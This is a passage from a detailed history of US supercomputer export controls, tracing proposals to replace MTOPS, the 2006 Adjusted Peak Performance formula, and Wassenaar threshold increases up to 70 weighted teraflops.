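Other experts proposed using the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful installed computers that the Universities of Tennessee and Mannheim had published twice a year since June 1993. Commerce could require a licence for any computer fast enough to rank 500th, or set the cutoff at 250th or 100th place to control fewer machines. As faster computers joined the list, the speed needed for that rank would rise, and so would the limit.

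This proposal needed measured speeds for hundreds of installed machines. The two universities already held these, so Commerce would not have had to collect private sales records. Manufacturers and computer users helped them compile the list by answering a questionnaire, so it depended on voluntary answers and could miss secret machines. Supporters valued the public test behind the rankings and expected the limit to move more smoothly, because one or two new chips could not suddenly change it. Under the Sandia rule in the example above, a single chip would have raised the limit by 75 per cent.

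The objections to Linpack also apply to the Top500, because measured speed depends on the software and designers can get around a chosen test. Manufacturers would also have had an interest in getting more large machines onto the list, because each new entry near the top raises the speed of the 500th machine.

A government official told GAO that the sales-based index was flawed because it had no basis in national security. A Top500 rank has no such basis either, because it reflects how much computing power organisations buy rather than what a weapons designer needs. But the limits that the government actually set also lacked one, since Defense officials acknowledged that the market had driven the choice of 190,000. Under either index, officials could have considered security when they chose the multiple or the rank. For example, with the Itanium, a multiple of eight gives a limit of 49,000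 and a multiple of 32 gives 196,000.

### Why the government adopted neither index

GAO recorded no formal decision against either proposal, apparently because nobody had examined them closely enough to make one. GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to compare the costs, benefits and technical feasibility of all the ideas. Commerce said the panel was unnecessary because the administration was already studying the matter, and Defense gave a similar answer. When GAO asked for documents describing these studies, neither department supplied any. Susan Westin of GAO told the Senate hearing that nobody, including GAO, had worked out which options were viable.

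The Defense Department had at least searched for another measure. In a January 2001 letter, Defense Secretary William Cohen told members of Congress that, after a year of work, the department had concluded that "no alternative approach is feasible". *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, from the computer industry's coalition, CCRE, quotes the letter. Cohen reasoned that hardware controls were already largely ineffective and would soon become more so. On this view, an index had little point because it could keep a limit up to date but could not stop anyone from linking computers that were below the limit.

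Commerce maintained that it could not replace MTOPS without an act of Congress, because the 1997 law required it to use that measure. GAO agreed that this was a legal issue, but thought the administration could ask Congress for a change once it had chosen a new measure. The law also required a report and a waiting period before the level for advance notice could rise, so an automatic rule could not have raised it.

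The indexes also lacked strong supporters by 2001. The security agencies had opposed automatic indexing in 1999, and the reviews every six months already gave companies much of what an index would have given them. The industry was now asking for an end to performance limits on commercial computers, and an index would have prolonged them.

### Whether to control hardware at all

Three reports in 2000 and 2001 rejected MTOPS but disagreed about what should follow:

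| Report | View of performance limits | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, December 2000 | MTOPS is outdated and needs replacing | Have experts assess the alternatives, and have Defense work out any countermeasures needed against foreign military computing |
| Defense Department, February 2001 | Buyers could easily get around MTOPS controls by late 1999 | Abandon MTOPS controls and protect national security software |
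| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 2001 | No measure adequately captures the performance of a system | End controls on computer hardware, protect military software, and help the armed forces adopt commercial technology faster |

The February 2001 report more likely came from the office of Delores Etter, the deputy under secretary for science and technology, than from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to the board, but Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) reported that Etter released it. The holder of her post had also told GAO earlier that the department was starting to study software that would run on only one type of machine or destroy itself if tampered with.

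The board had taken a similar position in a December 1999 report on globalisation. It advised the department to protect only essential military technologies that no other country had. Processors did not qualify, as Intel alone had more than 50,000 authorised dealers worldwide.

John Hamre, who had argued against indexing as Deputy Secretary of Defense in July 1999, was now president of CSIS, a Washington research institute. Bennett told the 2001 hearing that Hamre said he had changed his mind because he feared that American manufacturers shut out of foreign markets would fall behind, and that the Pentagon might then depend on foreign suppliers. Phillips replied that the Pentagon was already moving towards mass-market computers, which foreign companies would increasingly supply anyway. Tier 3 had accounted for only five or six per cent of American sales a few years earlier, so limits on those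 sales were unlikely to decide whether the industry kept its lead.

CSIS had assembled a commission of 28 people from industry, government and universities. Washington Technology's *Study* (2002) reports that Thompson and Senator John Warner opposed the commission's main recommendation in a letter that CSIS included with the report. They agreed that the armed forces should adopt new technology faster, but argued that ending all hardware controls would help other countries catch up. The computer industry's coalition supported the recommendation.

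The proposal to control software instead also had a weakness. Most of the officials and industry representatives whom GAO interviewed thought that classification, export controls or commercial secrecy already protected the software that could be protected. Ordinary commercial programs were too widespread to control. In written testimony for the March 2001 hearing, GAO found that the administration had not adequately assessed its other options. The administration was proposing to replace a weak control with new software controls that, Westin added, nobody had yet identified or developed.

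### The House vote of May 2003

In January 2001 Clinton recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the 1997 requirements. Members of both parties introduced repeal bills that year, but none became law. As of February 2003, there was still no consensus on what, if anything, should replace MTOPS (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Supporters of MTOPS argued that it gave everyone a common standard and that an imperfect standard was better than none.

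On 22 May 2003 David Dreier, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have repealed the existing rules 120 days after the bill became law. The President would have had to consult congressional committees before introducing new ones. The House rejected the amendment by 217 votes to 207.

Three years earlier the House had voted 415 to 8 to shorten the waiting period for increases, according to the Office of Rep. David Dreier's *House Overwhelmingly Approves Dreier Amendment on Computer Export Controls* (2000). That measure let the President raise the limit sooner, but he still had to explain the increase to Congress. The 2003 amendment would have ended that duty before anyone had agreed on a new system. Lofgren's side saw the amendment as a way to modernise the controls, and the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Republicans Vote Down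 Critical Amendment to Enhance National Security* (2003) called the vote crucial for the technology industry.

Repeal would have removed less than it appeared to, because the notice level had been the same as the licence limit since March 2001 and the advance notice procedure no longer covered any exports that didn't already need a licence. The procedure had blocked some exports before then. Companies filed more than 3,700 notices between February 1998 and September 2000, and 204 of these led to licence applications. Commerce approved 39 with conditions and did not approve the other 165. Commerce and Defense thought these small numbers showed that the procedure was not useful. GAO could not judge, because nobody had analysed how the blocked exports would have affected security.

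The on-site checks that the law required had fallen far behind. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that more than 700 were outstanding in China, some for computers no longer fast enough to need control. By 2003 the requirements with the most practical effect were probably the President's reports and the use of MTOPS.

WTTL (2003), a trade newsletter, judged that the vote made Congress less likely to pass a general export control law acceptable to exporters. Meanwhile, Commerce kept using CTP with a higher limit. The Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2002 to raise the common computer level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that the United States had adopted the new level on 10 December 2003.

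Some people then proposed measuring computers in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) and setting a much higher limit. It would cover only the fastest machines, which few companies made and officials could track more easily. Critics replied that this merely exchanged one measure of speed for another. The State Department had objected similarly in 2002 to a measure in adjusted gigaflops (billions of such operations per second). It told GAO that the measure would have the same problems as MTOPS, favour some manufacturers over others, and be unacceptable to the other Wassenaar members. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted Adjusted Peak Performance, which uses weighted teraflops.

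## 2006: Adjusted Peak Performance replaces CTP

The United States had used CTP for computers for nearly fifteen years when it switched to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) on 24 April 2006. The change began in 2004, when the Defense and Energy Departments assessed the government's own computing needs and the results of speed tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained in the rule introducing APP that officials had identified a class of expensive, specially ordered computers that they could still control. CTP did not adequately distinguish these from machines built from ordinary chips.

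In 2004 Commerce convened a panel of experts, a step it had earlier told GAO was unnecessary. The panel agreed to replace MTOPS, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which had examined three alternatives to MTOPS in 2000, devised the new formula. It also drafted *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to applying the formula.

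The United States proposed a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005. Japan co-proposed the new formula, although the Japanese company NEC made the kind of supercomputer that APP rates most severely. In 2002 the State Department had expected the other members to reject a similar measure, but they accepted APP unanimously in December 2005. President Bush reported the change to Congress on 3 February 2006. The American rule took effect less than five months after the Wassenaar decision, compared with fifteen months for the level agreed in December 2000.

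Commerce had long maintained that it could not drop MTOPS without an act of Congress, but the President used the ordinary procedure for raising the limit. Bush (2006), in *Text of a Letter from the President*, notified four congressional committees of the new level under the 1997 law and did not mention any amendment to it, which suggests that the legal obstacle was smaller than Commerce had claimed.

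### The formula

APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or longer. The exporter finds how many of these operations a processor can complete in one clock cycle (FPO) and multiplies that by the clock rate (F) to get the processor's peak rate:

R = FPO × F

The exporter then multiplies each processor's rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

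The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. When R is in trillions of operations per second, APP is in weighted teraflops.

In 2006 manufacturers were starting to put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip. APP counts each core as a processor. For example, an AMD Opteron core completed two operations per cycle at 2.6 GHz, so its peak rate was 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these cores has an APP of 0.00624 WT.

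APP is much simpler to calculate than CTP. It does not discount the second and later processors or require anyone to divide a chip into computing elements. Exporters can usually find the clock rate and the operations per cycle in published sales literature. Some CTP calculations needed confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

A few machines were still hard to rate. Sun's T2000 server had eight cores that shared one floating-point unit, and each core had to wait 26 cycles for an addition to finish. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore counted 8/26 of an operation per cycle. At 1.2 GHz, the whole server was rated at about 0.00011 WT, a fourteenth of the rating of one Opteron core.

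The T2000 has a low rating because APP doesn't count whole-number arithmetic or logic operations, which most business software relies on. Codebreaking relies on them too, but the Stanford study had concluded in 1995 that codebreaking no longer justified the controls.

APP also leaves out arithmetic on short operands. CTP used each element's highest score across all operand lengths, and by 2006 cheap PC chips had multimedia instructions that performed several short operations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that CTP therefore overstated these chips' capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

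### Vector processors and the two weights

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. To qualify under the rule, it must have built-in instructions for rows of 64-bit numbers and at least two units that carry them out. It must also have at least eight vector registers, which are small stores inside the processor, each with room for at least 64 numbers. NEC's SX-8 supercomputer qualified, with four vector units and 64 registers that each held 256 numbers. PC chips have multimedia instructions that also work on several numbers at once, but the chips fell short of these minimums, so they got the lower weight.

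The weights turn a peak speed into a rough estimate of useful speed. Officials compared how close different designs came to their peak in important applications and on the Linpack speed test. They chose 0.9 for vector machines, which came closest. The other machines varied widely, and the Bureau described 0.3 as "a rough approximation" of their relative performance. It published none of the results with the rule, so outsiders could not check whether vector machines should count three times as much as others.

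Officials used Linpack measurements once, to choose the weights, and exporters calculate everything else from the hardware. This avoided the old objection that measured speeds depend on software.

But APP only partly corrects CTP's most serious fault, which was ignoring memory and the connections between processors. The new formula accounts for these only to the extent that its weights reflect them. A supercomputer with a fast, specially designed network gets the same weight of 0.3 as an office server with the same chips. The committee had accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for a formula that was easy to use, independent of software and open to government audit. According to its guide, tuning the software can double a program's speed on the same machine, which no simple formula can capture.

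### What 0.75 WT meant in practice

Dividing 0.75 by the weights gives the peak speed at which a computer reaches the limit. For ordinary processors it is 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops, and for vector processors 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 0.83 teraflops. The rates in the guide show how many processors a manufacturer could put into one machine before it needed a licence for China:

| Machine | Peak rate of one processor (billion operations per second) | Weight | Processors needed to exceed 0.75 WT |
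|---|---|---|---|
| Cray XT3 (AMD Opteron) | 5.2 | 0.3 | 481 |
| SGI Altix 3700 (Intel Itanium 2) | 6.4 | 0.3 | 391 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector) | 16 | 0.9 | 53 |
| Cray X1E (vector) | 18 | 0.9 | 47 |

The largest commercial servers were now well below the limit. A Hewlett-Packard machine with 128 Itanium 2 processors came to about 0.25 WT.

The formula adds processors together only if they share memory or if specially designed hardware joins them. Like CTP, it ignores ordinary networks, so a cluster of any size linked by Ethernet has the rating of its fastest single computer. For example, a cluster of 256 servers with four Opteron cores each has 1,024 cores and a rating of 0.00624 WT. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed has a rating of about 1.6 WT, 256 times as high, because Cray designed its own network.

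Some large commercial systems also benefited from this exclusion. SGI's Altix 4700 could have 10,240 processors, in twenty groups of 512. SGI's own hardware connected the processors within a group, but standard InfiniBand and Ethernet links connected the groups to each other, so the whole system was rated as a single group, at 0.98 WT. By the same reasoning, a company could have used groups of 390 processors, at just under 0.75 WT each, and linked any number of them without needing a licence.

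The argument for leaving clusters out is that no rule could stop people from building them. APP concentrates the control on vector machines and computers with specially designed networks, which clusters could not fully replace. But the rating no longer indicates how much computing power a buyer can obtain, because a buyer whose work can run on a cluster faces almost no limit.

### How officials chose the level

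The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the 0.75 WT threshold after looking at the computers that the Departments of Defense and Energy bought and tested, what Tier 3 countries could achieve with various designs, and which advanced machines the government could still control. It also wanted to treat comparable products alike, and it cited Chinese clusters on the Top500 list as evidence of foreign availability.

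For this comparison, officials must have added up the performance of all the computers in each cluster, which exporters do not do when they apply the formula. That was reasonable, because officials wanted to know how much computing power China already had. But it meant they were setting a limit on single machines based on systems that the limit did not cover.

GAO reviewed the decision in June 2006 and could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Commerce's working group had collected a large amount of data, but Defense officials acknowledged in interviews that they had not adequately documented how the data led to 0.75. GAO also questioned the Top500 evidence because the list's producers relied on a questionnaire and acknowledged possible errors. Commerce and Defense replied that they had checked the list against Defense's tests of comparable machines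 and found consistent results, but they did not document how many machines they had checked or whether any were in countries of concern.

The President's report also had the gaps that GAO had found in earlier ones. It gave selected examples of military uses, although the law required all of them, and did not assess how those uses would affect American security. Defense considered a complete list impractical because there were so many military applications and computers changed so fast. Its officials thought a strategic assessment of selected applications would be more useful to Congress. That objection is reasonable, but the report contained no such assessment. The administration also had not told Congress that it considered the requirement impractical or asked for relief from it.

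GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 increase could now be exported to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions. Defense pointed out that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine the American government no longer wants may still have military value elsewhere. Because Commerce had approved all 29 exports, the government mainly gave up the power to attach conditions to such sales.

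The effect on trade was just as small. The Bureau expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent over the next six months, a drop of six applications, which implies a starting total of about seven. The government estimated that its special paperwork for these exports took 78 hours per submission, so exporters would save about 470 hours in total. The Bureau added that the reduction might shrink as manufacturers brought out faster machines, since 0.75 WT was another fixed threshold.

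### How far the limit rose

The size of the increase is hard to see because the units changed, but it can be estimated from the other limits that the Bureau converted. American rules contained several performance levels that Wassenaar had not set, mostly for countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. To convert a level, officials found a chip with a CTP rating equal to it, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. The 6 MTOPS level, for example, was close to the rating of Intel's 386, a PC chip from the 1980s, and became 0.00001 WT.

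| Old level (MTOPS) | New level (WT) | MTOPS for each 0.001 WT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00001 | 600 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 5,000 |
| 6,500 | 0.0015 | 4,333 |
| 12,000 | 0.003 | 4,000 |
| 28,000 | 0.002 | 14,000 |
| 190,000 | 0.75 | 253 |

If the main limit of 190,000 MTOPS had been converted at the same rates as the limits of 2,000, 6,500 and 12,000 MTOPS, it would have become 0.038 to 0.048 WT. The actual new limit, 0.75 WT, was 16 to 20 times as high. This is only a rough estimate of the increase for machines with ordinary processors, but the processor counts support it. The old limit was just high enough to cover a server with 32 of the first Itaniums, while the new one allowed 390 of the faster Itanium 2. The increase was smaller for vector machines because of their higher weight. No computer became newly subject to licensing, since every machine at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below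 0.75 WT.

Bush had announced the previous limit 49 months earlier. If computer speeds had doubled every 18 months, they would have increased 6.6-fold in that time. The limit for ordinary machines rose much faster than that, as it had in 2001 and 2002.

The Bureau converted the 28,000 MTOPS level inconsistently with the others, giving it a lower WT figure than the 12,000 MTOPS level. The 28,000 MTOPS level applied to foreign-made computers with American chips bound for Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. At the rate used for 12,000 MTOPS, it would have become 0.007 WT. The Bureau gave no reason for tightening this limit, and its stated method was to find equivalents for existing levels, so a mistake is more likely than a change of policy.

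### Checking the Bureau's examples

Wassenaar set lower levels for software and technology used to develop or produce computers, at 0.04 WT on its basic list and 0.1 WT on its list of more sensitive items. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the members had based the 0.04 level on forecasts of which chips would be in production by the end of 2007. Its example was a dual-core Itanium running at 4 GHz, rated at 0.0384 WT.

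One such chip could not have reached the published figure of 0.0384 WT. According to the Bureau's guide, each Itanium 2 core completed 4 operations per cycle, so a dual-core chip completed 8. At 4 GHz that is 0.032 teraflops, and multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives an APP of 0.0096 WT, a quarter of the published figure.

The example therefore fits a server with four dual-core chips. The Bureau did not say that it meant one, but four chips was a common size for a server, and the only other explanation is a future core that performs four times as many operations per cycle. The Bureau almost certainly meant a four-processor machine, if "processor" means a chip, though under APP's own definition that machine would have eight.

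The forecast was also optimistic. The fastest Itanium 2 in the December 2006 guide ran at 1.6 GHz, and four dual-core chips at that speed have a combined performance of only 0.015 WT.

The Bureau made a similar mistake when it wrote that the 0.1 WT level would limit production of vector machines such as a four-way "Cray XE", presumably the X1E. Four X1E processors come to only about 0.065 WT. These mistakes did not change any limit, but they made the reasoning behind the limits harder to check.

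### Rewriting the rest of the regulations

The Bureau had to amend fifteen parts of the export regulations to introduce APP. In about forty places, it replaced the name of a licence exception, a reference to CTP or a number in MTOPS. It also deleted the separate section on high-performance computers, which was over a decade old, and moved the reporting duties that Congress had imposed in 1997 to another part.

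The Bureau kept the CTP formula but moved it to the chapter on electronics, where several rules on microprocessors and the technology for making them still depended on it. For a time, an exporter might have to rate a chip in MTOPS and the computer containing it in WT.

While making these changes, officials found an exemption that had had no effect for eight years. Since the mid-1990s, the government had been required to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain goods for military, police or intelligence buyers in countries it designated as supporting terrorism. Computers of up to 500 MTOPS were exempt. The exemption originally covered machines between 260 MTOPS, where national security controls began, and 500. In 1998 the starting point for those controls rose to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered any computers. The Bureau conceded that officials had "repeatedly overlooked"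 the 500 MTOPS limit as they raised others. The oversight did no harm, but it shows how easily officials can miss a limit when the numbers are scattered through the regulations.

On 2 May 2006, eight days after publishing the new rule, the Bureau used the Federal Register to correct four errors in it. The most serious was in a licence exception for technology, which had "exceeding 0.1" instead of "not exceeding 0.1". Read literally, the exception covered the more sensitive technology and excluded the less sensitive.

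On 22 March, the Federal Register's *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) removed a duplicated paragraph and some leftover references to missile controls, and simplified the wording of the same licence exception. The old wording had allowed the exception for everything in the category, with a performance limit on one group of items. The new wording unintentionally allowed it only for particular items that met a performance limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) removed this restriction on 7 June, more than thirteen months after the original rule, and corrected a reference to a control number that did not exist.

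### The claim that APP ended in 2007

APP remained the measure for computers after November 2007, although the encyclopedia article *Adjusted Peak Performance* wrongly states that the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it that month with a measure in plain gigaflops or teraflops. The rule in question, the Bureau's *December 2006 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2007), lists in its title the categories of goods it covers, and Category 4 (computers) is not among them. The error may come from the rule's coverage of Category 3 (electronics), where CTP had still been used for microprocessors. A later American rule, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, raised the APP level for computers, as the Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2009.

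## 2007 to 2026: increases agreed at the Wassenaar Arrangement

After 2006, the computer threshold rose seven times, from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops (WT). The United States waited for the Wassenaar members to change the common list before amending its own rules, whereas in 2002 it had raised its limit without the other members' consent.

The table gives the month of each Wassenaar decision and the date American exporters could first use the new level. The last column comes from the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers*, which cites the legal notices that amended each line. Hong Kong is not a member of Wassenaar, but it copies its control list.

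| Level (WT) | Wassenaar decision | Report to Congress | In force in the US | Lag in months | Hong Kong notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | 24 April 2006 | 4 | 2006 |
| 1.5 | December 2009 | 7 February 2011 | 24 June 2011 | 18 | 2010 |
| 3.0 | December 2011 | 16 March 2012 | 2 July 2012 | 7 | 2013 |
| 8.0 | December 2013 | 1 July 2014 | 30 August 2014 | 8 | 2015 |
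| 12.5 | December 2015 | 1 June 2016 | 20 September 2016 | 9 | none |
| 16 | December 2016 | 27 July 2017 | 25 September 2017 | 9 | none |
| 29 | December 2017 (probable) | 2018 (probable) | 24 October 2018 (probable) | 10 | 2021 |
| 70 | December 2021 | 13 January 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 15 | 2023 |

The 29 WT level is the least certain entry. The American limit was 16 WT in September 2017, and the European Union's list had 29 WT by 2020. The increase was most likely agreed at the December 2017 meeting. The American rule implementing that meeting's agreements, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), is dated 24 October 2018.

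The years in the Hong Kong column are firm, but the level each notice introduced is partly inferred from other changes made at the same time. Hong Kong seems to have adopted 1.5 WT a year before the United States did. It then fell behind and apparently went straight from 8 to 29 WT in 2021. For about five years, its exporters probably faced a lower limit than American exporters did, although both places followed the same list.

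### One decision a year

According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Wassenaar and the other export control regimes each hold yearly meetings of officials with policy, licensing, enforcement, technical and intelligence backgrounds, who meet in separate groups. They report to a plenary meeting of all the members, which decides on changes to the control lists.

A member government proposes a new performance threshold for computers, technical experts discuss it during the year, and the plenary accepts it in December if nobody objects. Each government then changes its own law. The plenary meets once a year, so a proposal that fails has to wait until the following December. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA Plenary 2016 Chairs Statement* (2016), for example, shows that the December 2016 meeting scheduled the next one for Vienna in December 2017.

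The whole process could take more than two years from the announcement of a new chip, as it did with eight-core processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), two leading chip makers announced these processors in the spring of 2010. The members did not change the computer level that December. They agreed on 3.0 WT in December 2011, and the United States put the new level into law in July 2012. Manufacturers needed some of that time to build the chips into large computers, so the delay for those computers was shorter.

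American exporters were worse off than this suggests, because their limit was still 0.75 WT in the spring of 2010. It doubled in June 2011 and doubled again a year later.

The American rules do not name the country that proposed each increase. Outsiders know who asked for the 2002 and 2005 levels, but they cannot tell from the rules who wanted the later increases or what evidence those advocates offered.

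### Where the time went

The median lag between a Wassenaar decision and the change in American law was nine months. The 60-day wait that Congress requires after the administration's report accounts for only two of those months. In 2014, 2017 and 2023, the new level took effect exactly 60 days after the report, the earliest date the law allowed. Most of the delay came while officials were preparing the report, which took two to seven months in most years but 14 months after the 2009 decision and 13 after the 2021 decision.

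The Bureau usually puts all of a year's Wassenaar changes into one rule, covering everything from body armour to lasers. Comparing computers with the other goods shows how much the reporting duty added:

| Wassenaar decision | Other goods | Computers | Extra delay for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 7 September 2010 | 24 June 2011 | 290 days |
| December 2011 | 2 July 2012 | 2 July 2012 | none |
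| December 2013 | 4 August 2014 | 30 August 2014 | 26 days |
| December 2015 | 20 September 2016 | 20 September 2016 | none |
| December 2016 | 15 August 2017 | 25 September 2017 | 41 days |

In 2012 and 2016 the 60 days ended weeks before the Bureau published its rule, so the higher computer threshold was delayed by the rule's changes for other goods. The duty to report therefore added little delay for exporters in an ordinary year.

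The 2009 decision was the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put most of that meeting's changes into force but delayed the increase in the computer threshold until the President had reported to Congress. He reported five months later, after the next plenary. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) came out on 20 May 2011, five weeks before the computer threshold agreed in 2009 took effect.

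Part of this delay was avoidable even after the report. The computer rule, in the Federal Register (2011), also moved Albania and Croatia from Tier 3 to Tier 1, and the law requires a 120-day wait before a country can leave Tier 3. The new level could have taken effect in early April, but exporters waited until late June because the Bureau put both changes in one rule.

In the same rule, the Bureau said it did not ask for public comments because a delay would stop the United States from meeting its commitment "in a timely manner" and damage its credibility with the other members. Eighteen months had already passed since the decision, so a comment period of a month or two would have made little difference.

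### The published reasons

In its rules, the Bureau justified the increases almost entirely by the progress of processors. For the increase to 1.5 WT, it wanted to keep control of the leading computers and release older ones. When the members doubled the limit to 3.0 WT, it pointed to the number of cores on a chip. Almost all high-performance computers already used chips with four or more cores, and the Bureau expected six-core and eight-core chips to spread as quickly as four-core chips had in 2009. A manufacturer could then double a machine's rating by replacing four-core chips with eight-core ones, without changing anything else in the design.

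The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) gave a similar reason for 8.0 WT and added that each core could do more 64-bit arithmetic than before. This explains why the limit rose by more than the increase in cores alone would suggest. For 12.5 WT, the Bureau (2016) referred readers to the President's report for the justification. For 16 WT, the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) cited "Moore's Law", the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

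None of these explanations mentions a weapon, or a military problem that a buyer could solve at the new level but not at the old one. The reports to Congress were supposed to cover that. In the published rules, though, the threshold had become a measure of what the industry was selling, much as Defense officials had admitted in 2002.

### A slower pace than in the MTOPS years

The level rose 93-fold between the December 2005 and December 2021 meetings, doubling on average about every 29 months. The American limit had doubled about every ten months between 1993 and 2002.

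If the level had doubled every 18 months, a pace often used as a rule of thumb in the 1990s, it would have reached about 1,200 WT by the end of 2021. The members chose 70 WT, but large servers do not seem to have improved at that pace either. In 2006 a large commercial server from Hewlett-Packard, with 128 processors, was rated at about 0.25 WT. By late 2021 large servers were approaching 29 WT. If these machines are comparable, the rating of a large server doubled about every 27 months, so the limit rose at nearly the same rate as the performance of the products it was meant to leave uncontrolled.

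The increases varied widely in size. The one in December 2016, a year after the previous increase, was 28 per cent, while the one in December 2021, after a four-year gap, was 141 per cent. Small yearly increases keep the limit closer to the performance of computers on the market, but each requires the American government to submit a report to Congress and issue a new rule.

The United States alone sets the limit for countries it accuses of supporting terrorism, and that limit rose much faster, from 0.00001 WT in 2006 to 0.0128 WT by June 2011. The new limit was 1,280 times the old one and roughly equal to eight AMD Opteron cores of 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 4* (2012) still gives 0.0128 WT in December 2012, after the main limit had doubled again.

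### A larger change that left the number alone

At their December 2014 meeting, the members changed which processors count towards the 8.0 WT level but kept the level itself. Until then, an exporter had to add together the performance of processors that shared memory or were joined by specially designed hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) removed the second condition, so since May 2015 American exporters have had to do this only for processors that share memory. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone.

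One example is the Cray XT3, whose processors had separate memories and were connected only by Cray's own network. Under the 2006 wording, a machine with 1,024 processors was rated at about 1.6 WT. Under the new wording, the exporter would rate each processor separately, at 0.00156 WT. For a machine of this design, the amendment lowered the rating about a thousandfold, a far greater relaxation than all the increases from 0.75 to 70 WT combined.

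The Bureau said the change tightened the focus on "the more capable shared-memory computer systems". This aim is reasonable because clusters of ordinary servers could already do much of what a machine like the XT3 did. But in 2006 officials had kept specially designed networks in the formula because they thought clusters could not fully replace such machines, and the 2015 rule does not explain why this was no longer true.

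A separate control remained on equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. The members have left this limit unchanged for much longer than the computer level. Hong Kong last amended the entry in 2010, and the limit was still 2 gigabytes per second in July 2025. The old limit probably caused so little trouble because the entry excludes ordinary network adapters.

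By 2011 manufacturers were adding accelerators, such as graphics processors, to the general-purpose cores in a computer. That December the members agreed a note that requires exporters to add up all the processors and accelerators that work at the same time on one piece of silicon. At the same meeting they ended a control on fault-tolerant computers, which are designed to keep working when a part fails. Fault tolerance had once been a speciality of military aircraft and telephone networks, but the Bureau now considered it commonplace.

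### Comparison with the Top500

One proposal that GAO described in 2000 would have tied the limit to the 500th machine on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. To show what effect this would have had, the table compares the list's figures with the limit. It converts each APP level to a peak speed by dividing it by 0.3, the weight for ordinary processors.

| November list | Measured speed of the 500th machine (teraflops) | Level agreed the next month (WT) | Peak speed at that level (teraflops) | Limit compared with the 500th machine |
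|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| 2009 | 20 | 1.5 | 5 | a quarter |
| 2013 | 118 | 8.0 | 27 | under a quarter |
| 2021 | 1,650 | 70 | 233 | a seventh |

The Top500 measures a machine's speed with the Linpack test, and the result is always below the machine's peak speed. The limit was therefore even lower relative to the 500th machine than the last column shows.

The 500th machine on the Top500 list became about a thousand times as fast in these 16 years. If the members had tied the 2005 level to it, the limit in 2021 would have been about 750 WT, more than ten times the level they chose. However, most machines on the list are clusters, and the APP formula does not add up the computers in a cluster. The limit would have risen with the computing power that large organisations were buying, while the members were tracking the speed of a single server, which grew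 much more slowly. Eventually the limit would have been too high to control any of the machines it covered.

### Why few people objected

After 2006 the thresholds covered very few products, and no longer covered the workstations and desktop computers that had caused the disputes of the 1990s. In 2017 the Bureau estimated that the increase to 16 WT would not change the number of license applications, because the limit was "keeping pace with advancements" in the technology. Each increase mainly prevented new servers from coming under control and released few machines that were already controlled.

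Because Wassenaar's European and Japanese members had agreed to the same limit, American companies could less easily repeat their old complaint that it sent customers to foreign rivals. The remaining complaint was about delay, as in the 18 months after December 2009.

Companies still cared about the levels for software and technology because these affected whom they could employ. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. In 2012 the Bureau raised one such limit, for the design of processor cores, and said this would help chip makers whose foreign staff worked on future products. In 2016 it abolished a government review of foreign employees that companies had needed before using two of the licence exceptions. Neither change involved a public argument about supercomputers.

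The lack of controversy is weak evidence that the levels were right. The Bureau adopted them without a formal comment period, the published explanations were a few sentences long, and few people outside the industry had reason to read them. Congress could have objected after each report. The Bureau noted in 2012 that Congress had not contested the increase to 3.0 WT.

### The reporting duty, Russia and the current level

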